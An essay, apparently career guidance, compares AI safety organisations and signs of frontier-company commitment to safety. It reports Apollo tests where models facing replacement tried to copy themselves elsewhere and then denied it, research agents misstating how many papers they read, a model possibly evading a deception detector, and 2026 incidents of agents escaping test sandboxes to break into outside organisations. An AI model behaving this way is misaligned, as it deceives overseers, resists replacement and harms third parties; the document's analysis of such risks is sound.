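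Another possible defence was that Elicit only gave advice. Cale objected that if this were enough, people could build an ordinary artificial general intelligence and never let it act. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, agreed that for such a system there is little difference between advising and acting, so Ought's long-term case did not depend on that distinction. His agreement made Ought's position more credible, since a person who follows a very persuasive adviser's plan is acting on the adviser's behalf.

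Cale raised the risk of misuse, suggesting that high-quality reasoning was about the most general purpose a tool could have and that someone could use such a tool to plan military robots. Ought answered that a tool is seldom as good for other purposes as one designed for them, which is a weak reply when the tool's intended purpose covers almost everything. Ought also said that misuse resembles problems people already deal with, and that it could monitor and restrict use. The point about monitoring is stronger, but only as long as Ought can see what users are doing. Cale asked whether Ought would reconsider the product if it could not monitor use, and the published session contains no reply.

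### Did Ought answer the question about speed?

Cale also asked whether he was right that Ought did not think it was advancing capabilities relevant to general AI. Stuhlmüller said no, but explained only that the case for alignment did not depend on Elicit merely giving advice, which left open whether the work advanced capabilities. Another question was whether Elicit would speed up research towards general AI. The person asking said the answer would heavily influence their decisions, but the published session contains no reply.

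Ought had addressed the worry four months earlier, in a comment under its April 2022 summary. It expected Elicit to lead to more and better thinking about how to reduce extreme risks, and to move machine learning towards methods that are easier to align. It accepted that Elicit would also contribute something to capabilities, but argued that a tool useful enough to speed up capabilities research a lot would be very useful to safety researchers too.

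However, Elicit might not reduce risk if it helped alignment and capabilities research equally. Suppose it made both 2% faster for a year. Alignment research would advance by about a quarter of a month, and dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner by the same amount. That lowers risk only if a month of alignment progress reduces risk more than getting dangerous capabilities a month sooner increases it. Otherwise, Ought would have to help safety researchers more than others, or change how other developers build AI. Ought said it meant to focus on safety research, especially conceptual work, but admitted "We're not doing this very well today".

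Elicit probably had very little effect on capabilities in 2022. Users told Ought that it saved them one to two hours a week, which is 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour week. It had 10,000 monthly users from all fields, so few can have been capabilities researchers, and those researchers spend much of their time on experiments that a literature search does not shorten. But for the same reasons, Elicit must have given alignment researchers little direct help. The case for Ought as an alignment organisation therefore depended mostly on its method and on whether other developers would adopt it.

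### Why some job-seekers were unconvinced

People looking for alignment work did not always see the connection. One software engineer wrote on a forum that he could easily imagine an automated research assistant helping in other fields, but not making much difference to alignment research. He was even more doubtful that it would improve AI governance. He also noticed that Ought mostly wanted front-end and full-stack engineers, who build the parts of a product that users see and the systems behind them. In August 2022 it was also hiring for machine learning, operations and product analysis.

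Ought answered such doubts by arguing that alignment ideas need to work in practice. In its earlier experiments, it had found choosing a suitable task about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, the staff often could not tell whether the method was wrong or the task was badly chosen. A product with real users showed which tasks mattered. It could also prove that a safer design can compete, so that other developers would copy the design out of self-interest.

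This gives an engineer working on the interface an indirect part in alignment. Her work helps alignment if Elicit persuades other developers to build systems from parts that people can check. If researchers like the product but no developer changes how it trains models, she has built a useful tool for science but hasn't helped alignment. A colleague who studies which tasks can still be done well when split into smaller ones produces knowledge about alignment in either case.

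### From nonprofit to company

Ought told the forum in 2022 that its product work and research sometimes conflicted. The best way to fix a problem for users might be to use a larger model, which would teach the team nothing about alignment. Ought expected to have a "harder time making good choices here" if it were a for-profit.

Thirteen months later, most of Ought's staff worked for Elicit, a for-profit company. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, which is now a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Three board members with no conflicting interest in the new company, Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Paul Christiano, made the decision to sell. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years. It may resume activities if Elicit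 makes money for its investors.

Elicit raised $9 million at the time of the split. Its investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and people with expertise in alignment. In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation. Venture capital let the team build a much larger product than donations probably would have, but the investors expect a return. As a nonprofit, Ought had been able to tell a worried reader that it had no obligation to make anything commercially successful.

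Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, shows how this affects what Elicit works on. Elicit cannot start with problems that lack good revenue potential. Its best market so far is health economics, the part of a drug company that estimates whether a medicine is worth its price. About 30% of the 20 largest drug companies have signed agreements with Elicit. Elicit acknowledges that much of this work is persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile, and that the field is not the most central one for managing the arrival of advanced AI. It plans to prove itself there and then expand quickly into government and policy.

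The plan makes sense, since reasoning about conflicting evidence on a drug is somewhat like reasoning about a policy. But it delays most of the AI safety benefit until after commercial success. The same update gives 2030 as a median guess for when AI companies would rather lose all their human researchers than all their AI systems. That leaves about four years to persuade drug companies and then reach the people who make decisions about AI.

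### What became of process supervision

The idea had its clearest success in 2023, when OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared two ways of training a reward model, a model that scores another model's work. The reward model learned from feedback on final answers under outcome supervision, and from feedback on each step under process supervision. Process supervision did significantly better on a standard set of mathematics problems, even when the researchers judged only the final answers.

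OpenAI presented the study as a step towards aligned AI, but better mathematics is also a capability, so the result could count as progress on both. It also supported Ought's hope that supervising a system's steps need not make it perform worse. But OpenAI's version was narrower than Ought's. People gave feedback on the reasoning that one large model wrote out, and the model itself remained as hard to understand as before. The written steps may not match the calculation that led to the answer. Ought intended its separate parts to make such a mismatch less likely.

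The next generation of reasoning models was instead trained on outcomes. Developers let a model write a long chain of reasoning about a problem, check the final answer automatically, and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. In January 2025, after OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 had shown how well this kind of reinforcement learning could work, Elicit's *Against RL* called reinforcement learning "at best an intermediate step" towards safe, superintelligent systems. DeepSeek had reported that an early version of R1 produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages. *Against RL* warns that this may get worse, because training on outcomes doesn't reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. Elicit had a rival approach to sell, but the article describes the same pressure that Ought had worried about in 2022.

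By 2026 Stuhlmüller was describing today's models as "outcome trained". In *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described telling several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the side effects of a type of cancer drug. When his team asked the agents how many papers they had read, their answers showed that they had not analysed 100. He acknowledged that this was an informal test by a competitor. Still, it is the kind of failure Ought had predicted, because someone who looked only at the finished report would not have noticed it.

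Elicit now adds the process on top of models that their developers trained on outcomes. An agent writes a short program in a language Elicit designed, for example to screen every paper and then extract the same data from each one that passes. The software runs these steps exactly as written, so the agent cannot skip a paper and claim to have read it. Each step still calls one of these outcome-trained models. Stuhlmüller considers it an open question how much of the solution is checking the process and how much is checking results better.

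Others have taken up parts of the approach, for different reasons. OpenAI's study aimed at both performance and alignment. Stuhlmüller thought Anthropic had recently released a feature for running workflows with similar properties, mainly useful for reliability, though he had not followed it closely. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, understood that frontier companies try not to reward or punish a model's written reasoning during training. This leaves out the approach's training on steps, but lets the companies check the reasoning for signs of trouble without teaching the model to write what they want to see.

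People have also stayed interested in the idea for safety reasons. *Thoughts on process based supervision*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that by January 2025 people also called it MONA, or myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The system learns to take single steps that an overseer approves of, and gets no reward for what happens later. The essay traces the phrase "process-based supervision" through the writer Holden Karnofsky. He cited a 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and his co-founder Jungwon Byun, but said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. Ought therefore deserves some credit for spreading and testing the idea, but probably not for most of its influence.

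Ought had wanted other developers to adopt its approach because it worked better, not because it was safer. This is a sensible way to spread a method among competing companies, but it gives them little reason to keep the method once something else works better. In the main training of reasoning models, developers seem to have chosen to reward outcomes instead.

### How the verdict changed

Elicit has moved away from some of Ought's original arguments. One, in 2022, was that less can be hidden inside a small model. Elicit now uses frontier models, and in December 2025 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of four models at extracting data and writing reports. People can still inspect the workflow, but the models in it are now too large for the 2022 argument to give much reassurance.

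Letting people inspect a workflow also only helps if they do it. Across 994 medical reviews, Elicit reported success rates of 95% for finding papers, 97% and 99% for two rounds of screening, and 96% for extracting data. If each figure is the chance that a relevant finding gets through that stage, and errors are independent, about 88% of relevant findings get through all four. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, an independent collection of studies, concludes that Elicit's accuracy in extracting data varies by field and that people should verify the results.

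Elicit also does more work without being asked each time. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes an agent that can search for new evidence every week, update a summary and report what changed. A person still reviews the result, so the agent is far from acting freely in the world, but it does more than answer one question about one paper.

Most of Elicit's users are still academics and other individual researchers, though drug companies have become its main commercial focus. Any help it gives to capabilities research is hard to measure. Elicit named OpenAI among the organisations whose researchers used it in 2023, and one of its sample questions asked for all the datasets used to study logical reasoning. Outside developers can now build Elicit's search into their own software (Prasad, 2026, *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*). Ought's promise to monitor misuse is harder to keep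 when another company's agent sends the queries. Elicit also pays frontier companies to use their models, though this can be only a tiny part of their income. It does not compete with them to build the most capable general model, and nothing suggests that it has sped them up much.

Ought could fairly be called an alignment organisation in 2022. It was testing a specific way to supervise AI systems more capable than their users, it depended more on donations than sales, and it had little effect on capabilities. People could reasonably doubt that its approach would work, but that is true of most alignment research. In 2026, Elicit is better described as a research software company with a safety aim. On its recruitment page, *Shape the future of research*, Elicit tells applicants that alignment is part of how the company will succeed, because customers pay for truthful answers in high-stakes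 work. Truthful answers about drugs are valuable, but customers can pay for them without anyone learning anything about how to supervise a system that outperforms its supervisors.

An applicant therefore has to look at the specific job. In February 2026 the openings included a machine learning research residency and a job selling to large customers. The resident might work on turning hard-to-check tasks into ones people can check, which is still close to Ought's original purpose. The salesperson would help AI safety mainly if revenue from drug companies later pays for the move into policy and government.

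## How do other organisations with a stated safety purpose compare?

Elicit states much the same purpose as Ought did in 2022, although its customers and its sources of money have changed. A mission statement is therefore a poor way to compare employers. Five questions are more useful, and outsiders can often answer most of them:

1. What does the organisation produce?
2. Who uses it?
3. Who pays?
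4. What does it publish?
5. What would change in the world if it succeeded?

Users and funders influence what the staff do next, and publication determines who else can build on the results. The hardest question is what happens if the organisation succeeds, because answering it means following the plan to its end. Suppose two start-ups both employ former alignment researchers and sell software to frontier AI companies. One finds hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and the other removes duplicate text from training data. If the first succeeds, companies will release fewer sabotaged models, whereas if the second succeeds, every customer will get a more capable model for the same money.

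80,000 Hours says there are many more promising ways to work on AI risk outside frontier companies than there used to be. People who work outside them usually have less access to the strongest models, computing power and inside information, but they are also less likely to do harm. Working elsewhere doesn't guarantee a lower risk of harm, since some of these organisations build their own models or sell to companies that do.

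### Conjecture's secrecy policy

Conjecture was a for-profit alignment start-up in London that, like Ought, combined safety research with products. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in March 2022. Leahy and Black had already co-founded EleutherAI, an open research community whose GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were the largest openly released language models of their time. Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and soon had more than 20 staff.

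Conjecture's founders expected alignment research to turn up ideas that would also make AI more capable. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out what staff should do with them. It defined an "infohazard" as information that would bring general AI closer if it spread. One example was code that trains networks faster. Another was the fact that Conjecture was interested in a published technique for faster training, since this could draw attention to the technique.

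Staff at Conjecture had to label every project secret, private or public. Each secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it, and they could not discuss it with anyone else, including colleagues. Staff could share private information with a less strictly defined group, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation. Any new technical project that might conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start out secret. Staff could make private information public only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed.

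Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of *n* people keeps every secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks is *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, this is 74% if *p* is 99%, 21% if *p* is 95%, and 4% if *p* is 90%. At 95%, sharing a secret with five people instead of 30 raises the chance of keeping it from 21% to 77%.

With this policy, Conjecture took the side effects of alignment research more seriously than most organisations did, but the policy also made Conjecture hard to judge, even from inside. Leahy could see every secret project, while other staff ideally would not know how many there were. An engineer could have worked there for a year without learning whether colleagues were advancing capabilities. Leahy would also decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case Alfour would decide. Anyone who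 leaked deliberately would lose their job.

### A new agenda

For most of 2022, Conjecture's researchers worked on interpretability and on ways of thinking about language models. One of their better-known ideas was that a language model is a simulator that can imitate many characters, so asking about the model's goals makes little sense without knowing which character it is imitating.

In November 2022 Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in human-like steps, so that people can follow how they reach an answer. This resembles Ought's process supervision. Many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after the change.

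Conjecture compares its approach to that of the Wright brothers, who learned to control a glider before they worried about the motor. It says it builds aeroplanes and that language models are only the engines. The comparison explains the idea well, but the Wright brothers practised on gliders with no engine. Conjecture was building its own language models at the same time, and called them state of the art.

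Conjecture also needed something to sell, so it released a transcription tool in early 2023 and later looked for partners for a programming product. Its *Tactics* promised customers that they could review every step of what their AI software did. Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out plans for 2025 and beyond in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, and warned that AI on its current path was far more likely to end badly than to deliver its benefits.

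In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that tries to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Conjecture's website still described a working company in June 2026, so an applicant relying on it would have had information that was months out of date.

### The critique of Conjecture and its reply

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They thought all its public research together would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a full conference paper. They also criticised it for growing to more than 20 people before it had a promising research direction.

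The critics' argument about money applies to other safety start-ups too. Investors with little interest in alignment will want a profitable product. If Conjecture found one, a competitor could copy it and build a better version on a state-of-the-art model. Conjecture would then have to train state-of-the-art models itself, which would add to the race, or rent them from a frontier company, which would help pay for that company's next model. The founders held most of the votes, so nothing outside the company would stop them from dropping the secrecy policy under this pressure. The critics suggested a rule passing control to an independent board once the company reached a certain value.

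The critics saw EleutherAI as a warning. It had released open models to help safety researchers, and some of them used the models. But the founder of Stability AI recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI, then raised $100 million to train his own large models. The critics also questioned whether Leahy and Conjecture had described themselves accurately to funders and officials. This criticism relied partly on confidential sources, so readers could not check it.

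The critics generally recommended working at most other AI safety organisations instead. They made an exception for a few people who were excited by cognitive emulation, could work with little mentoring, and were confident they could resist pressure to work on capabilities.

Conjecture called the assessment a hit piece that selectively used outdated information from confidential talks with funders. The critics answered that more than 90% of the assessment came from public information and their own impressions, though they softened the tone and removed some details. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak. It mainly argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors or markets demanded it. On this view, worrying about a small start-up's effect on the race is a distraction, and anyone who wants to slow the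 race should oppose those companies and push for a ban. Conjecture also pointed out that none of the three companies' leaders had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

This was a fair challenge to critics who recommended the alignment teams at those companies, and the critics accepted that Conjecture had contributed far less to the AI race than OpenAI or Anthropic. But the challenge did not explain how Conjecture would resist commercial pressure. One reader defended the research by arguing that Conjecture was trying many risky ideas in the hope that one would succeed, so most of the early results were bound to look poor. The critics asked how anyone could judge an organisation that had already spent a lot of money, if not by its early results.

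The doubts about Conjecture's research have proved more accurate than the fears about the AI race. Its cognitive emulation approach did not replace the usual way of building AI systems, and Conjecture closed without becoming a frontier company.

### Two other builders of models

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers whose work made deep learning successful, started LawZero in Montreal in 2025. It also builds AI, but it has no investors who need a return. In an October open letter to AI researchers (*Bengio*, 2026), he describes it as a nonprofit building AI that will not scheme. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million that month, and Bengio says there is a plan to secure billions more.

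LawZero's main idea is a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. Developers could use it to check an agent that does have goals. Suppose a company's agent tries to delete a folder of old backups. The checking system estimates a 3% chance of serious harm, which is above the company's 1% limit, so other software blocks the action. If this works well enough, companies could run useful agents without having to trust them.

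A system that predicts consequences very well is also a powerful capability. Someone who copied it could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. LawZero's choices about publication and security therefore matter more as its research succeeds. Public money removes shareholder pressure, but governments may want economic or military advantages in return.

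Safe Superintelligence has a similar stated aim but very different funding. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024. It said it would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had no product or published research programme.

Safe Superintelligence has no product, so its staff don't have to please customers every quarter, but outsiders also have nothing to test. Advancing capabilities is half of the company's plan, so the usual defence of a capabilities-adjacent job, that the capabilities are a side effect, doesn't apply. Someone who takes a research job there has to believe that the company will recognise when safety has fallen behind and will then slow down, even though investors have paid for speed.

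### Do evaluators help the companies they test?

In its reply to its critics, Conjecture also accused the Alignment Research Center (ARC) of helping to make GPT-4 look safe. In early 2023 an evaluation team at ARC tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers, and found that it could not yet do so. Later that year the team became a separate nonprofit called METR.

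METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It also studies whether AI makes people more productive. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR depends on donations. In 2025 it said it did not take payment from developers for evaluating their models, though it did accept free access and computing credits.

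Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, tests AI models for scheming, which means pursuing their own aims while hiding this from their developers. In December 2024 it reported that five of six frontier models had schemed in at least one of its tests. In a typical test, Apollo gave a model a strong goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it. Some models then tried to copy themselves to another server, and some of those later denied it.

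Critics of this work say that it gives developers a target. An evaluation task consists of a problem, an environment to work in and an automatic score, and developers need the same things to train an agent by reinforcement learning. Companies can also use a well-known measure to see what their rivals have achieved and try to beat it.

Paul Christiano, who led ARC, answered this objection in July 2023. He accepted that sharing information about what language models can do might attract investment, but thought it still significantly reduced risk, because governments and companies that know what AI can do are more likely to prepare for it. He also thought that agents that reason in readable language are relatively easy to supervise, and that holding them back, like holding back RLHF, could make later progress more sudden. The objection is right, however, if alarming results lead mostly to more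 investment rather than to preparation.

METR keeps many of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, although developers can write similar ones. Its staff also have to make agents perform as well as possible, because a careless test would miss a dangerous ability. An engineer at METR may therefore spend weeks on the same problems as an engineer at a company that sells agents, but the results go to different people and serve a different purpose.

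The other complaint is that evaluators give false reassurance, and the record is mixed. In August 2025, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose catastrophic risks of the kinds it had examined. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this and had received information that outsiders normally never see, but readers cannot know what the report would have contained without the approval requirement. Apollo's work earlier that year is evidence against the complaint. It advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people too often, and Anthropic published this advice when it released a later version.

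METR has also argued that testing a model just before release is not enough, because a company can misuse the model internally, or lose control of it, months earlier. Evaluators do the most good if companies have to act on bad results. A company that is free to ignore those results can still advertise that it invited independent testers.

A newer nonprofit, Sampura Research, combines evaluation with help for developers. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that the founders have raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. They plan to build a "judge" that helps companies stop their models from exploiting loopholes. It could refer cases to a person when its AI part is uncertain, and a leaderboard would compare it with judges that use only AI or only people. If the judge works, cheating will be harder to hide. It would also give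 developers a more accurate reward to train on, so a company might use it to make models more capable as well as more honest. A job applicant could ask Sampura whether companies may use the judge in training, and for which tasks.

80,000 Hours warns that governments and third-party evaluators may worry about the independence of applicants who used to work at a frontier company, especially if they still own shares in it.

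### Epoch AI and the founders of Mechanize

Epoch AI studies how fast AI is progressing and what drives that progress. Its purpose, to inform people about where AI is heading, is less directly about safety than METR's. Many people who worry about AI risk rely on its data, and donors who share that worry have supported it.

In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems it had collected from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. That day Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper to disclose that OpenAI had supported the project. Some of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's support when they contributed.

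Critics complained that contributors who would have refused to help OpenAI never got the choice, and that nobody could be sure how much OpenAI's score meant because it had most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set to check the results.

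In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different model in December, probably with more computing power, so the result does not show that OpenAI cheated. It does show that Epoch was willing to publish a number that made its funder look worse.

That same month Besiroglu and two other researchers from Epoch, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company called Mechanize, whose stated goal is to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces where developers can train AI agents. For example, an agent might have to fix a bug in a large program while its instructions change, and software would then score the result. Frontier AI companies are the obvious customers.

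Some people in AI safety felt betrayed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, took the announcement of Mechanize as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capabilities work. The founders disagreed that faster AI is bad, so they did not see their company as a betrayal. They argued that automating work would create enormous wealth and raise living standards, and that delaying these benefits would also do harm. They have also argued that full automation will eventually come whatever any one company does. If that is true, it weakens both the case against Mechanize and the case that Mechanize does much good by hurrying.

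The founders had learned at Epoch how to measure AI systems and write tasks for them, skills that are valuable to anyone who trains agents. Epoch could not control what they did after they left, and it had published its research for everyone, including people who want to regulate AI. Its records of trends can help a government prepare, but they can also help an investor decide where to put money. Someone who wants to work at Epoch for safety reasons should find out who commissions the project she would work on, and whether she could tell contributors who it is.

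### Goodfire and training with interpretability

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, sells interpretability tools. Its investors, who include Anthropic, valued it at about $1.25 billion in February 2026. It has also worked with biologists who wanted to know what a model of DNA had learned.

That month Goodfire described a plan to use interpretability during training, which it calls intentional design. In one experiment, its researchers built a detector for the internal activity that accompanies made-up claims in a small open model. They then rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing claims the detector flagged. Goodfire reported that made-up claims fell by more than half.

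Many safety researchers are wary of this method because a model can earn the reward either by no longer making things up or by making them up in a way the detector misses. If developers did the same with a detector for deception, the model might still deceive people without being detected, and the developers would have lost one of the few ways of catching it.

Goodfire responds that developers already shape models in training without knowing what the models learn, and that leaving out interpretability would keep it that way. In its experiment, the detector also read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could not evade detection in the easiest way, by changing its own internal activity. The model might still learn to phrase false claims so that the frozen copy does not react. Testing it with other detectors that were not used in training would help to reveal this.

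If Goodfire succeeds, companies will be able to correct specific faults in a model, and the same tools may let them add specific abilities. An applicant could ask which detectors Goodfire would refuse to train models against, and whether it would sell its tools to a customer who only wanted better performance.

### Theory at ARC, and MIRI's turn to policy

ARC continued theoretical research after its evaluation team left. In its best-known problem, an AI guards a diamond and reports what its cameras show. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera. If the AI's training rewarded reports that people find convincing, it might know about the picture and still report that everything looks fine. ARC wants a method for getting the AI to report what it knows.

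In some of its later research, ARC tries to estimate from a network's structure how likely a model is to do something very rare. Random testing often misses such behaviour. If a model behaves disastrously on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the problem. Donors fund this work, and ARC publishes much of it. Few capabilities researchers are likely to use the results soon, so the main risk for a theorist is that the work never becomes practical.

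The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its purpose more than once. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 under another name to speed up the arrival of AI, but soon concluded that AI would be dangerous by default. For many years its researchers worked on the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. In 2018 MIRI started keeping most new research private by default, partly to avoid advancing capabilities. In 2020 it said that its newer research directions had progressed less than it had hoped.

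In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication first. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the AI race, and most of its theorists left that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers arguing for an international halt. MIRI's governance researchers also drafted a treaty that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The reasons for a mathematician or a policy researcher to apply were therefore very different in 2025 from what they had been in 2017.

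If MIRI's current work succeeded, it would directly slow capabilities research. But its history shows that warnings can have the opposite effect. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate general AI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find early funding. Altman may have exaggerated, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to their first major investor. MIRI's defenders can reply that general AI is no longer an obscure idea, so another warning is much less likely to inspire a new company.

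### The answers side by side

The date beside each name is the period that the answers describe.

| Organisation | What it produces | Who uses it | Who pays | What it publishes | What changes if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (2025) | Theory for predicting and explaining what models do | Alignment researchers | Donors | Papers and research notes | Developers can find rare or hidden failures |
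| MIRI (2025) | Policy research and public argument | Officials and the public | Donors | A book, reports and a draft treaty | Governments halt the race to superintelligence |
| METR (2025) | Tests of what AI agents can do | Developers, governments and forecasters | Donors | Results and methods, but not all tasks | People see dangerous abilities in time to act |
| Apollo Research (2025) | Tests for scheming | Frontier companies and governments | Donors, and possibly developers | Papers and summaries of tests | Developers do not release models that scheme |
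| Epoch AI (2025) | Data, forecasts and benchmarks | Researchers, officials, investors and developers | Donors and clients, including OpenAI | Most data, but not all benchmark problems | People understand where AI is heading |
| Mechanize (2025) | Simulated workplaces for training agents | AI developers | Investors and customers | Essays, but few of its environments | AI does all human work sooner |
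| Goodfire (early 2026) | Tools for reading and changing models | AI developers and scientists | Investors and customers | Some research | Developers choose what models learn |
| Conjecture (closed 2026) | Language models and software with steps people can check | Business customers | Mostly investors | Some research and its secrecy policy | AI reasons in ways people can follow |
| LawZero (October 2026) | AI that predicts without having goals | Developers who need to check their agents | Donors and governments | Its scientific plan | Companies can run agents without having to trust them |
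| Safe Superintelligence (late 2025) | No product yet | Nobody yet | Investors | Almost nothing | A private company has a superintelligence that it considers safe |

Many of these answers will have changed by the time somebody applies. For Apollo, the least certain answer is funding, because it works closely with developers and outsiders cannot easily tell how much they pay it. LawZero has a commitment of government money, but the further billions are only planned. Almost everything about Safe Superintelligence is uncertain except its goal and its investors. Goodfire cannot guarantee that its detectors will keep working after developers train against them, because that is a scientific question.

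## Which signs show how seriously a frontier company takes safety?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that safety is central to their work, publish policies on dangerous capabilities, and employ alignment researchers. To compare them, an outsider needs evidence that a careless company would be unlikely to produce.

A company's statement about safety is weak evidence because careless companies can easily make the same statement. Suppose half of all frontier companies are careful and half are careless, and that 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones publish a page about their commitment to safety. Finding such a page raises the chance that a company is careful from 50% to 51%. Now suppose 40% of careful companies would delay a profitable product over a safety problem, but only 5% of careless ones would. Seeing a company do this raises the chance that it is careful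 to 89%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a sign is useful when careful companies give it much more often than careless ones.

A safety measure can require a large sacrifice and still be a poor sign of how seriously a company takes safety. If a court or a large customer would punish a company for doing nothing, even a careless company will act. So it helps to ask what the company gave up, what would have happened to it if it had done nothing, and whether outsiders can confirm that it did what it said.

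### Computing power for alignment

One sign is the share of its chips that a company gives to alignment researchers, because it could otherwise use those chips to train and run products for sale.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, Superalignment, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within those four years. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

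The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of its first-year total is less than 1% of its fourth-year total. OpenAI did not publish how it divided its chips, so outsiders learned about the shortfall only because people left the company and talked about it.

A company's figure for its safety work can be accurate but misleading, because it can include work such as RLHF, which also improves the product. An applicant could ask the head of a safety team how much computing power the team requested last quarter, how much it got, and who decided.

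### Promises in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Specific promises in a framework are useful because outsiders can check whether the company kept them.

Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the promised definition was incomplete, because the policy had general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests Anthropic had also promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision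 from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up document that few people would have opened.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the original pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help. In place of the pledge, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

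The argument is coherent, and the reports give outsiders more to examine than a bare pledge did. But the pledge mattered most when Anthropic faced competition. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on one index and level with it on another. Anthropic could easily conclude that this is not a significant lead.

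Frameworks can also make the more open company look worse. Critics could catch Anthropic changing its promises because it had written them down in detail. A company that promises only to "take appropriate measures" never has to announce that it has dropped a commitment. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards, so Anthropic's new position is not unusual.

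### Pauses and a shelved release

A company that delays can lose customers and give rivals time to catch up, so a delay is usually better evidence than a policy. There were several delays in the summer of 2026, though all of them followed serious incidents.

In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

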